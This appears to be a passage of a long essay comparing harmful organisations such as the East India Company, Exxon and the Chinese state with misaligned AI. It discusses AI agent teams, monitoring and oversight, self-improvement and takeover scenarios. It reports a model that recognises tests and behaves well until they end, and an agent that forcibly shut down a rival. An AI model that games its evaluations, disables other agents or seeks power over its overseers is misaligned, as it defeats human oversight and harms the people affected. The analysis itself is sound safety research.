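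Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *Delegated Misalignment* that delegation made most of the six models they tested more likely to carry out harmful requests, but made Claude and Kimi, a Chinese model, less likely to. Teams of Claude agents may therefore be good at refusing plainly harmful requests but bad at noticing harm that emerges only when the parts of a task are combined.

### What made the teams safer

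Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. On the sepsis task, a group chat closed about nine tenths of the gap for Mythos Preview and almost half of it for Opus 4.7, but none of it for Opus 4.6. The group chat was unreliable on the news task.

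The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down what the finished system had to do to be safe, and put one coder in charge of making sure that it did, with permission to change anybody's code. On the sepsis task, this brought teams with every model back to about the level of a single agent. It worked nearly as well on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. In the consultancy, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar effect.

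Palmen could only advise her managers, but the safety lead could repair the system without consulting the coder who had made the mistake. AI organisations are also much easier to reform than human ones. A developer can rearrange a team of agents and run it thirty times to see whether it behaves better, while the Dutch state took ten years to abandon one harsh reading of a law.

But a company that judged its AI teams by their business results would have little reason to appoint a safety lead, because on the two software tasks a safer system nearly always cost more or attracted fewer readers. The best-performing teams in the first study were also often the least ethical, so such a company might well choose the teams that most needed a safety lead.

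## How organisations differ from one another and from a misaligned AI

The five historical cases and the experiment with AI teams look like this side by side:

| Case | Goal, and whom it left out | Who knew of the harm | Who could have stopped it | How it kept going | What ended or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Profit, then tax revenue; Bengal's farmers | Officials in Calcutta at once, London months later | Parliament | Taxes that paid for soldiers; shareholders among MPs | Its need for a bailout in 1772; the rebellion of 1857 |
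| Fossil fuel companies | Profit; people harmed by warming | Exxon's managers from 1977; governments too | Governments, some of them owners | Demand for fuel; lobbying; doubt | Partly cheaper clean power, so far |
| Chinese state, 1959–61 | Grain and steel targets; farmers | Local officials; Mao in part | Mao and other Party leaders | False reports; punishment of critics | The Xinyang report of October 1960 |
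| Dutch tax authority | Fraud caught and money recovered; parents who made mistakes | Its managers and the courts | Ministers, parliament, courts | Warnings that went nowhere; a harsh reading of the law | A lawyer, the ombudsman, an MP and journalists |
| Equatorial Guinea, the worst of the oil states | Wealth for the ruling circle; most citizens | The rulers | The president | Oil money and guards | Nothing yet |
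| Teams of AI agents | The client's profit or budget; borrowers, readers, patients | A few agents, often none | The researchers | Narrow tasks; ignored objections | The end of the experiment |

Every case except Equatorial Guinea involved a proxy target. There, Obiang's circle wanted the oil money itself and obtained it. Filtered reports did the most damage in China and the Netherlands. Exxon's leaders received the bad news, but it made little difference, so better reporting would not always have been enough.

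Divided responsibility is common too. The Company shared the government of Bengal with the nawab's officials, two Dutch ministries shared responsibility for childcare benefit, and the AI agents each had a small task. In China, by contrast, so much depended on Mao that the policy was dangerous to criticise but fairly quick to reverse once he changed his mind. The organisations also differed in how they could influence their overseers. The Company had shareholders in Parliament and the oil firms had lobbyists, while the Dutch authority merely controlled much of what its parliament saw. The AI teams had no influence over the researchers.

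The motives varied more, from fear in China to greed in Bengal. Correction took about a year in China after Mao accepted the facts, while in Bengal 93 years passed between the East India Company's takeover of taxes and the end of its rule.

Many tax offices have crude targets and patchy reporting without causing serious harm, so the shared features are better seen as conditions that allow such harm than as reliable signs of it. Critics of the comparison with AI mostly accept that organisations can do serious harm, but they object that organisations lack several abilities that would make a misaligned AI dangerous and have some restraints that an AI might lack.

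### Members who can refuse

A tobacco company's staff may help it sell cigarettes to strangers, but they would not help it kill everyone, including themselves. Critics therefore see a limit on organisations that would not apply to a machine such as a paperclip maximiser, which has no people inside it to object. A board could conceivably manoeuvre itself into a decision that destroyed its own members, but firms hardly ever act against the private interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once.

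The cases support the idea that human members restrain an organisation when it harms them or their families, but much less when it harms anyone else. The sepoys rebelled, and Liu Shaoqi turned against the Great Leap Forward after seeing his home province. But the Company's officials kept collecting taxes during the famine, and Exxon's managers stayed at work although their own grandchildren would live in a warmer climate. People with a small part in a harmful project can easily think that someone else would do their job if they resigned. Human members are thus good protection against extinction, since it would kill them too, but rather poor protection against a famine that affects other people.

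Refusing also achieves little if the organisation can manage without the person who refuses. Mao could replace a defence minister, but the Company could not replace its sepoys. AI agents are easier to replace than either. In the consultancy run by Shen and colleagues, the other agents stopped emailing those that refused. A developer could also keep restarting such an agent with different instructions until it agreed.

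Developers can train a model to refuse harmful orders, and every copy will share that training. An army is safer if all its soldiers refuse to commit an atrocity than if only a few do. But the copies also share any gaps in the training, so 10,000 copies of one model may all overlook a problem that someone awkward in a group of 10,000 people would usually notice.

### Skill at work that can be divided

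Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different people can work on the wings, the engines and the electronics. In Go, by contrast, a company the size of Microsoft could have hired one of the strongest players alive in 2010, but adding thousands of weaker players would have helped very little. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world, which chose its moves by voting over the internet. Critics think business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. When a company outsmarts its competitors, it usually has a few exceptionally able people in charge.

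An organisation can also collect ideas from many people and use the best. Suppose that the quality of a person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If everyone's ideas vary independently, the expected quality of the best one rises slowly with the size of the group:

| People | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best idea | 100 | 115 | 125 | 132 | 139 |

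Each tenfold increase in staff brings a smaller improvement than the last. Colleagues also tend to think alike, which reduces the gains further. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is r, the gains are multiplied by √(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.75 they halve, and even 10,000 people reach only 119.

An organisation also needs someone to recognise the best idea. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake, and it won the game. A committee of strong players would probably have voted against that move.

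None of the organisations in the table needed a brilliant strategy to do harm, and an AI of fairly ordinary ability might not need one either. But the critics are right that we can learn little from history about a far cleverer opponent. British ministers could imagine what the Company's directors might do next because they would have had much the same ideas in the directors' place, but they could not have relied on this against an agent with plans no human had thought of.

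Teams of AI agents have become very good at some kinds of work that can be split into parts. In September 2026, about 10,000 of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. They proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI organised the work. Some groups of agents tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. The researchers encouraged the groups to explore different approaches and later passed the most useful findings between them.

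This collects many ideas while keeping the correlation between them low. The agents also had little trouble recognising good ideas, because a program called Lean can check every step of a proof. Few tasks suit a large team so well, and no proof checker can test a plan for winning a war, so the result is weaker evidence about strategy than about research. The number of agents also doesn't fully explain the result, because they used an internal model that was significantly more capable than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

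### Speed and copying

A tax office with a thousand clerks can process a thousand returns in the time one clerk takes to process one, but a return that needs an hour's thought still takes an hour. Organisations can do a lot of work without being quick to react, and critics think this is one reason governments can keep up with them.

Hiring more people speeds up only the work that people can share, whereas faster thinking also speeds up work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a project has 10 days of sequential work and 90 days of work that can be shared. With n people, it takes 10 + 90/n days. One person needs 100 days and a team of 90 needs 11, but no team can finish in less than 10. If AI agents did everything 20 times as fast, a team of 90 would need 11/20 of a day, or about 13 hours.

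The Navier–Stokes project shows how much AI teams already differ from firms. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the agents worked for about 88 hours, and that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. For 10,000 agents, that is roughly $17 per agent per hour. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). If all the agents worked throughout, each averaged a message about every 20 minutes and the equivalent of about 30 words a second, more than ten times as fast as people talk. No company could find 10,000 mathematicians for four days' work, let alone get them all started within a day or so.

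People still directed the project. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem, has questioned how OpenAI reached its result so quickly. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw his unpublished work. The dispute matters much more for deciding who deserves credit than for judging how fast a company can now copy and deploy its agents.

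An overseer would struggle to follow an organisation like this, because the agents sent about 30,000 messages an hour, far more than any board or parliamentary committee could read. An AI monitor can read as fast as the agents write, which could help a great deal. But the overseer would then depend on the monitor's reports and would need an independent way to check them.

An AI's speed helps it less outside a computer. Crops take a season to grow and factories take months to build, so people would have more time to respond to an AI that needed either. An AI that could do most of its damage through software, or by persuading people, would not face these delays.

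### Improving their own thinking

A company cannot redesign its employees' brains. Critics add that companies rarely try even simpler ways to think better. For example, few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. This may be because managers do not want to see their confident forecasts proved wrong. Attempts at reform often produce only more rules and meetings.

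Organisations have adopted double-entry bookkeeping, statistics and computers, and reason much better as a result. But these improvements took decades to spread, and competitors could copy them. AI systems can change much faster. When a further-trained version of OpenAI's model became available during the Navier–Stokes effort, the company switched its agents to it.

In this case, people did the upgrading. The greater worry is an AI that does the research to improve AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the first five take just under two years and the next five take about three weeks. If each takes as long as the first, ten improvements take ten years. If good ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each improvement takes longer than the one before.

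Nobody knows what q would be, but it could not stay below 1 forever, because experiments need chips and time. We cannot determine q from the history of organisations, because no company or state has ever been able to improve itself in this way. If q were well below 1 for even a few rounds, this would probably matter more than any other difference between an AI and a firm.

### Coherence

Unlike the imaginary paperclip maximiser, real companies often get distracted from their goals. A chief executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison, or let a competitor take the market because fighting back is too much trouble, and employees pursue their own careers. Critics conclude that a company is a poor model of an agent that puts everything it has into a single goal.

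AI systems may also turn out to be poor models of such an agent. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six by coherence, meaning how well one fixed goal could explain each entity's behaviour. Within each group of living creatures, organisations and AI models, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. But the volunteers often disagreed about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that intelligent behaviour may look incoherent only because people cannot follow the plan behind it.

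Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study on which Sohl-Dickstein also worked, tried to measure this directly. They compared a model's answers over repeated runs and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has a squared error of 9, all of it from variance. The first model is consistently wrong, as an agent with the wrong goal would be, while the second is unreliable. The researchers defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

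The researchers found that errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned and the more actions they took. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but not on hard ones. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they tested models from the summer of 2025, which newer models have long since surpassed, and used only tasks with a clearly defined target.

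The measure also has a problem. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online reply, points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent even though it makes hardly any errors. A rock would count as perfectly coherent. The reply also objects that the study largely assumes away the possibility that an AI hides its real goal. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thinks it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

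The East India Company's members quarrelled but still worked together to take money out of Bengal, which supports Jakub's view. Random differences between people tend to cancel out in a large group, but a shared aim does not. Suppose each member pushes 1 unit in a common direction and adds a random push with a variance of 25. For one person, the random part makes up 25/26, or 96 per cent, of the average squared push. If 100 people's random pushes are independent, the variance of the group's average push is only 0.25, and the random share falls to 20 per cent.

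The same thing could happen with AI. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several of a model's answers made its errors more coherent. Many erratic agents could therefore still push steadily in a direction nobody chose, if their training had given them all the same slight bias. Poor coherence makes a carefully hidden plan less likely, but Bengal shows that it does not rule out serious harm.

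### Rivals of equal strength

A company that tried to take over the world would have to deal with governments, the public, its suppliers and other companies, all made up of people who think about as fast as its own staff. Critics fear that a misaligned AI might face no comparable opponents. If one laboratory were two months ahead and its AI did research at ten times the human pace, the AI could do 20 months of human research in those two months. Copies of the AI might also cooperate perfectly, while human conspirators may betray one another.

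No such gap was visible in September 2026. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium Prize problems. It then learned that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The leading groups seem to have been close together, at least in this area. A gap could open quickly if AI research began to speed itself up.

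The cases also suggest that rivals are good at stopping one organisation from becoming all-powerful, but much worse at protecting bystanders. The Company enlarged its army partly because it feared other Indian powers. If one oil company had stopped drilling, the others would have sold the fuel instead. China's leaders wanted to overtake Britain. Farmers and customers benefited most from rivals with different interests, such as solar firms, opposition politicians and newspapers. Several powerful AI systems might likewise keep one another in check while all ignoring humans.

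AI agents might not be very different from one another. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that AI agents doing legal work will probably rely on a few underlying models, so one model's faults could appear in many places. An agent that drafts a law and another that interprets it might share a blind spot. Rivalry would be more likely to provide safety if the AI systems watching one another came from different developers and had different training.

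### Punishing directors and punishing AI agents

Courts can punish the people inside an organisation, which often deters crime more easily than fining the organisation. Suppose a crime would earn a firm £50 million and has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered. The fine would have to exceed £1 billion to make the crime unprofitable on average. But the manager arranging it might get only a £200,000 bonus. If this manager would pay £10 million to stay out of prison, a 5 per cent chance of prison is as bad as losing £500,000, so the manager will refuse. The principal–agent problem did great damage in Bengal, but here it protects the public, because the person who takes the risk gets only a small part of the gain.

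Courts do not always punish organisations or their leaders severely. Warren Hastings was acquitted, and the tobacco companies mainly had to publish corrections. Still, most directors want to avoid prison. An AI agent has no freedom, family or pension to lose, and legal scholars disagree about what could deter it instead.

Kolt considers several possible penalties for AI agents. Authorities could shut them down, ban them from certain activities, confiscate their assets, or alter or destroy them. Kolt gives three reasons why this might fail:

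- Developers and users may not want to build in penalties that could cost them money.
- It may become impossible to shut down agents more capable than people.
- The threat may not deter them, because their motives could be quite unlike those of a person or a company.

Kolt also considers an alternative based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart argued that in a well-functioning legal system, people treat the law as a standard for their own conduct rather than obeying only to avoid punishment. AI agents with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching, and might respect its purpose instead of looking for loopholes. But it would be hard to tell such an agent from one that had merely learned to do well in tests of obedience.

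Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want the law to give AI agents incentives of their own. They agree that courts should be able to trace an agent's actions to the people behind it. But those people cannot foresee or supervise everything it does, just as a supermarket cannot watch every employee. It would be absurd if courts could hold only the supermarket liable when an employee murders someone. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent need not be conscious to respond to penalties. It only has to pursue a goal and notice that breaking the law would make that goal harder to reach.

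It is hard to find the right agent to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If they care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess and give her savings to Betty before a court can take them. AI agents are even harder to tell apart because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear.

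Their solution is an "A-corp", a kind of company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, and every action in its name would need a digital certificate. The agents in charge would need these resources whatever their goals, so a large fine would hurt them. They would also have reason to keep out agents with other goals. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and disappear, so most of those left should have stable goals and respond sensibly to the law.

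In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) opposes making AI systems legal persons, at least for now. People can trace a company's decisions to its human agents and shareholders, but even an AI system's makers may not understand what it did. If the system were a legal person, its makers could blame it and avoid paying. A court judgment against a driverless car would also be worthless if the car owned nothing. Chesterman prefers traceable code, strict duties to supervise AI, and a requirement to set money aside for possible harm.

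The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An A-corp would own assets, which answers part of Chesterman's objection, and Chesterman accepts that people could set up companies for AI systems as long as any limits on liability were clear. The more serious problem is that A-corps would give AI agents money and computing power, which a misaligned agent would want. Arbel and colleagues rely on competition to select well-organised A-corps, but Kuipers worried about corporations because the same kind of selection favours those that guard their wealth and fend off threats.

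None of these proposals would do much about an AI that had already escaped human control. Chesterman notes that licences, liability and penalties all depend on a state being able to enforce them, as Britain could against the East India Company's directors. The law can probably do more to prevent a loss of control, by making developers careful, than to reverse one.

### Where AI is more dangerous and where it may be safer

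A misaligned AI would be more dangerous than a company with the same goal because it would be faster, could copy itself, and would have no one inside who could refuse or go to prison. Not depending on people would also make it more dangerous, whereas even oil states still depend on them to some extent. Self-improvement could add enormously to the danger or hardly at all. It is less clear that an AI would be more coherent than a company, or that it would have no equals.

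Developers also have advantages over an AI that no parliament has had over a company. They can test an AI as often as they like before giving it any power, whereas nobody could rerun the Bengal famine to find out whether a different governor would have cut the tax. Developers can also retrain a model that behaves badly. A company's staff may resist a reorganisation for years, but a model will not resist retraining unless it has learned to.

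Developers can also inspect every number that determines a model's behaviour, whereas a court has to infer a director's intentions from memos and testimony. This advantage is limited at present because nobody can fully translate those numbers into goals. Even a partial method could be valuable, though, if it revealed signs of deception that were not apparent from the model's answers.

The main weakness of testing is that the test may differ from real life. The AI agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot would have passed any test that left the coin there. A more capable system might realise that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended, since this would help it to achieve almost any goal. Companies also tidy up before an inspection, but their employees can tell the inspector what happens the rest of the year.

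These advantages also depend on developers using them. A developer under pressure from competitors may test too little or ignore a bad result, and the government overseeing it may share its profits, as Parliament did with the East India Company. An AI that is easier to correct than a company is safer only if its owner wants to correct it or someone else can force the owner to.

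## Does the survival of a world full of corporations show that AI is safe?

Companies have existed for about four centuries without causing human extinction. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sees this as a problem for the usual argument that AI might cause it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something about as bad.)

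### Grace's substitution

The usual argument, as Grace sets it out, has three steps:

1. AI systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human will probably pursue goals, because such systems are useful and because training may produce them by accident.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous if the systems fully achieve them. Nobody knows how to specify what people want or how to make sure that training instils it, and a bad goal, such as maximising a company's revenue, can look useful for a while.
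3. Together, such systems could take control of the future from people, either quickly, through better technology and strategy, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

The same argument can be made with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals because their owners find that useful, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goal society would like it to have. Companies can do far more than any one person can, and they accumulate money and influence. A few details about machine learning do not apply to corporations, but Grace doubts that the argument depends on them. The argument would then imply that corporations will probably destroy humanity or take control of its future, which hardly anyone believes.

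An argument that leads to a false conclusion must contain a mistake or leave something out, but a flaw in the argument for AI risk does not show that AI is safe. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse because it is made of iron and carries heavy trains. The same reasoning applies to thousands of sound bridges, so it must be wrong or incomplete. This bridge may still have a crack, but the engineer has to identify it. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

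Grace's comparison is less secure for the slow route in the third step. Companies clearly have not destroyed humanity quickly, but it is harder to say whether they are gradually taking control. Somebody who blames oil companies for decades of delay on climate change might think they have already done so to some extent. Grace thinks people and other organisations can keep such problems under control. Four centuries of history mostly support her, but a slow process might still be under way.

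### How much survival proves

Suppose someone is undecided between two views. On the first, powerful agents with the wrong goals usually destroy humanity, and there was a 90 per cent chance that corporations would have done so by now. On the second, such agents practically never do. If the two views start out equally likely, humanity's survival reduces the probability of the first to about 9 per cent:

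(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

A narrower view is that only agents able to overpower everybody else combined are likely to destroy humanity. Humanity's survival alongside the East India Company and ExxonMobil is consistent with this view, since neither company had that much power. The history of corporations is therefore strong evidence against a sweeping claim about powerful agents, but hardly any evidence about the narrower claim, which is the one that worries most people who study AI risk.

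Even the 9 per cent may be too low, because a destroyed world has nobody left to consult the record. Suppose corporations kill everyone in 900 of 1,000 worlds like this one. People in the other 100 will all find that corporations have never destroyed their world, just as they would if corporations were harmless. If survivors were bound to see a clean record in both cases, the record is not evidence either way and the odds stay even. Philosophers disagree about this, and some treat a person's own existence as evidence. Ten times as many worlds keep their inhabitants if corporations are harmless, which brings the answer back to 9 per cent.

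Survivorship bias matters less than it first seems, however. It can hide only disasters that leave no witnesses, and a company that had enslaved humanity or killed half of it would have left many. A process that often destroys worlds should also produce narrow escapes. If each of the 1,000 worlds went through two crises, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, about 250 would survive, and people in all of them would remember two narrow escapes. No company seems to have come anywhere near wiping out humanity, though governments have a worse record.

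### Why governments may be the better comparison

The greatest danger from AI would presumably come from the most powerful systems, so it seems fairer to compare them with the most powerful organisations, which are governments. Together, governments hold roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and they have come close to using them several times. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Governments have also killed millions of people without a nuclear war, sometimes deliberately and sometimes unintentionally, as in the Chinese famine of 1959–1961.

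Companies have a better record partly because governments restrain them. No government would let an oil company keep nuclear weapons, but some oil companies might if they were allowed to. The East India Company had a large army and, for years, little supervision, and it behaved much more like a conquering state than a modern firm.

Grace's conclusion no longer looks absurd if we replace "corporation" with "government". An all-out nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, though it would probably leave survivors. But governments built nuclear weapons largely to deter one another, and their leaders had strong reason to avoid a war in which they might die. The danger came more from rivalry and false alarms than from a goal that ignored people's interests. No government has ruled the whole world or lasted forever, although new technology could conceivably make both possible.

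Governments full of people who wanted to live still took serious nuclear risks with everybody's lives, so human members are a less reliable protection against extinction than the example of companies suggests. But one of those people may have prevented a nuclear disaster in 1983.

### Three ways to repair the argument

Grace mentions three possible reasons why corporations have not destroyed the world: they consist of humans, who can restrain them; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough. Anyone who relies on one of these reasons has to add it to the original argument and show that AI will differ from corporations in that respect.

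The second step could be changed to say that AI systems will have bad goals *and nobody inside who would refuse to pursue them*. That excludes corporations, which have humans inside, but it doesn't show that catastrophe would follow, because courts, customers and rivals also restrain companies from outside. Grace points out that even very bad people mostly behave tolerably because it is in their interest. An AI with strange goals might do the same as long as trading with people served it better than fighting them. She expects incentives to work on a smaller range of goals as agents become more capable, so whether the revised step leads to catastrophe depends on how capable the AI is.

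Most defenders of the usual argument therefore rely on the claim that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or one in every 4,000 people alive, who only partly share its aims and spend much of their time coordinating. AI systems could keep improving far beyond what such a corporation can do. People have reasons to keep improving them, because some goals, such as ending all disease, are beyond anyone's present abilities, and others become harder through competition. For example, a political party whose opponent uses AI to win votes will want a better AI.

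On this version of the argument, developers will keep going until they build an AI that can take over the world, so it does not matter whether one slightly cleverer than the cleverest human could. This answers the objection about corporations, whose capabilities were never on course to grow that far, but it makes the argument depend much more on a forecast of how capable AI will become. Grace suggests a very wide range for the capability needed. If all AI systems together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably could not take over the world, whereas systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

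Sceptics reply that the capability needed for a takeover will keep rising too. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, and a modern force could probably have done it with far fewer. Yet 168 soldiers with modern weapons cannot conquer a modern country, because its army has modern weapons too. People may likewise get better at controlling AI, and may use some AI systems to restrain others.

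Whether that works depends largely on whether the AI systems would collude and how fast they improve. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, the law and everything else would have little time to adapt. Even several years might not be enough for governments that ignored the warning signs. People could also lose control without a single AI seizing power. They might still own everything on paper but find it increasingly hard to get what they want, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Some sceptics find this prospect less alarming and cite corporations as evidence, since people already deal with companies and states that can outsmart them and still live much better than people did in the Stone Age.

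On coherence, Grace thinks AI systems might pursue their goals only weakly. She imagines a series of thermostats. The simplest switches the heating on and off, a better one also opens windows, and the most extreme would fund research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. AI could be useful without being nearly that extreme. A system that behaved like someone trying to make Walmart profitable would plan and forecast, but it would not develop technology to control shoppers' brains. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules, and buyers of AI may too.

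Defenders of the usual argument answer that coherence matters less than what a system can achieve. They argue that if nobody has managed a task, any system that reliably succeeds at it must find a route nobody has thought of, and many such routes involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Many of the possible routes do seem dangerous, but a system need not take one of them. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem found a new proof without seizing power over anyone. Still, a lack of coherence is weak protection, as the example of Bengal shows.

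### How long "not smart enough" will last

Evaluators already use the same defence for real AI systems. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The report's first claim in support of that rating is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

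Three researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had seen only Anthropic's internal version of it and were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

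For centuries, limited ability has kept companies from overpowering humanity. It is also a good reason to think that a particular AI model is safe, but developers are spending enormous sums to remove that limit.

They also seem to be getting faster at it. METR spent about 11 weeks examining data from inside Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes its finding that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. The uncertainty is wide. A summary by the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Suppose that a dangerous ability was four years away at that earlier pace:

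| Speed of progress | Time until the dangerous ability |
|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 4 years |
| 1.3 times | 3 years 1 month |
| 2 times | 2 years |
| 3 times | 1 year 4 months |

This assumes that progress does not speed up further. It might, because METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that such measurements overstate AI's abilities, because benchmarks use tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work. The length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80 per cent of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. If Naam is right, the defence would last longer than the benchmarks suggest, but it would still be temporary, because the systems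 were still improving.

It might also fail without much notice. A company that is becoming dangerous has to hire people, buy things and win contracts, and its rivals and regulators can see much of this. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited partly because relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get bigger, and because models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even a few months ahead.

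### Chiang on capitalism and the fear of AI

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay that talk of dangerous AI reveals more about companies than about machines. *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), an online discussion, quotes the essay at length. Chiang wrote that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could just as well mean a kindly genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems, but that Silicon Valley imagines it as "no-holds-barred capitalism".

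His example was Elon Musk's story about an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. The AI can solve problems that no human could, yet it never evaluates whether its plan is a good idea. Nearly every adult has questioned their own plans at some point, but companies that pursue market share regardless of the consequences often have not.

Nobody had ever observed a superintelligence, so people who described one had to base its character on something they knew, and anyone who ran a technology company was already familiar with endless growth and the crushing of rivals. The harm that companies do is also documented, while the harm from a superintelligence was a guess. Chiang found it ironic that people wanted to make future AI friendly when society had not brought Facebook's or Amazon's goals into line with the public good. He suspected that they found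 friendly AI more fun to think about than regulation, just as a zombie apocalypse is more fun to think about than global warming. Political attention is limited, and a company facing an antitrust case might prefer to discuss the distant future.

Chiang hoped that companies would have the kind of insight that leads a person to rethink their priorities after a shock. He did not want to abolish capitalism.

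Insight might not help with the strawberry picker, though. One reader replied in the discussion that an AI that wanted only strawberries could step back, think hard about its plan and decide that it was excellent. Reflection changes what someone does when they also care about something else, as at least some people in companies do.

Conflict over resources does not require capitalism either. Grace describes one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could agree on red cubes, but if there is not enough energy for both projects, they become rivals. She also partly supports Chiang, because wanting something seldom makes conquest worth the trouble. For example, Grace would like some good romance, but taking over the universe would be a hopeless way to get it. An AI might reason differently if a takeover were easy, which is another reason capability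 matters so much.

There is now also some evidence from real systems. In one of the tests that ITmedia describes, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good ratings. An agent running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, forcibly shut down a rival. But Anthropic had trained the model and its researchers had set up the competition, so the result also fits the idea that AI systems could acquire some of the worse habits of the companies that build them.

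Another reader disputed that society had made no effort to align companies with the public good. The reader argued that generations of economists, politicians and regulators had tried and largely failed, which made it more believable that aligning AI would be hard, and that more powerful agents could make matters worse. This seems the best answer to Chiang. Misaligned companies and misaligned AI compete for time and money as problems to solve, but the existence of the first problem is no reason to doubt the second.

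Breakthrough Journal's more recent *p(Doom) Is Stupid* raises doubts similar to Chiang's. It argues that there is little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, and it expects the new risks to look much like old ones. But it accepts that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, and that software need not be autonomous to cause it.

### When companies run on AI

Corporations and AI are becoming harder to treat as separate dangers. A company that replaced most of its staff with capable AI agents would have fewer people who could refuse orders, and it might be much better at strategy. It would lack the features that best explain why companies have been survivable so far. Four centuries of experience with companies staffed by people would therefore be a poor guide even to the dangers of a company like this.

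Commercial pressure also affects how carefully firms develop AI. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in protest. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that new rules would not suffice without a change of culture.

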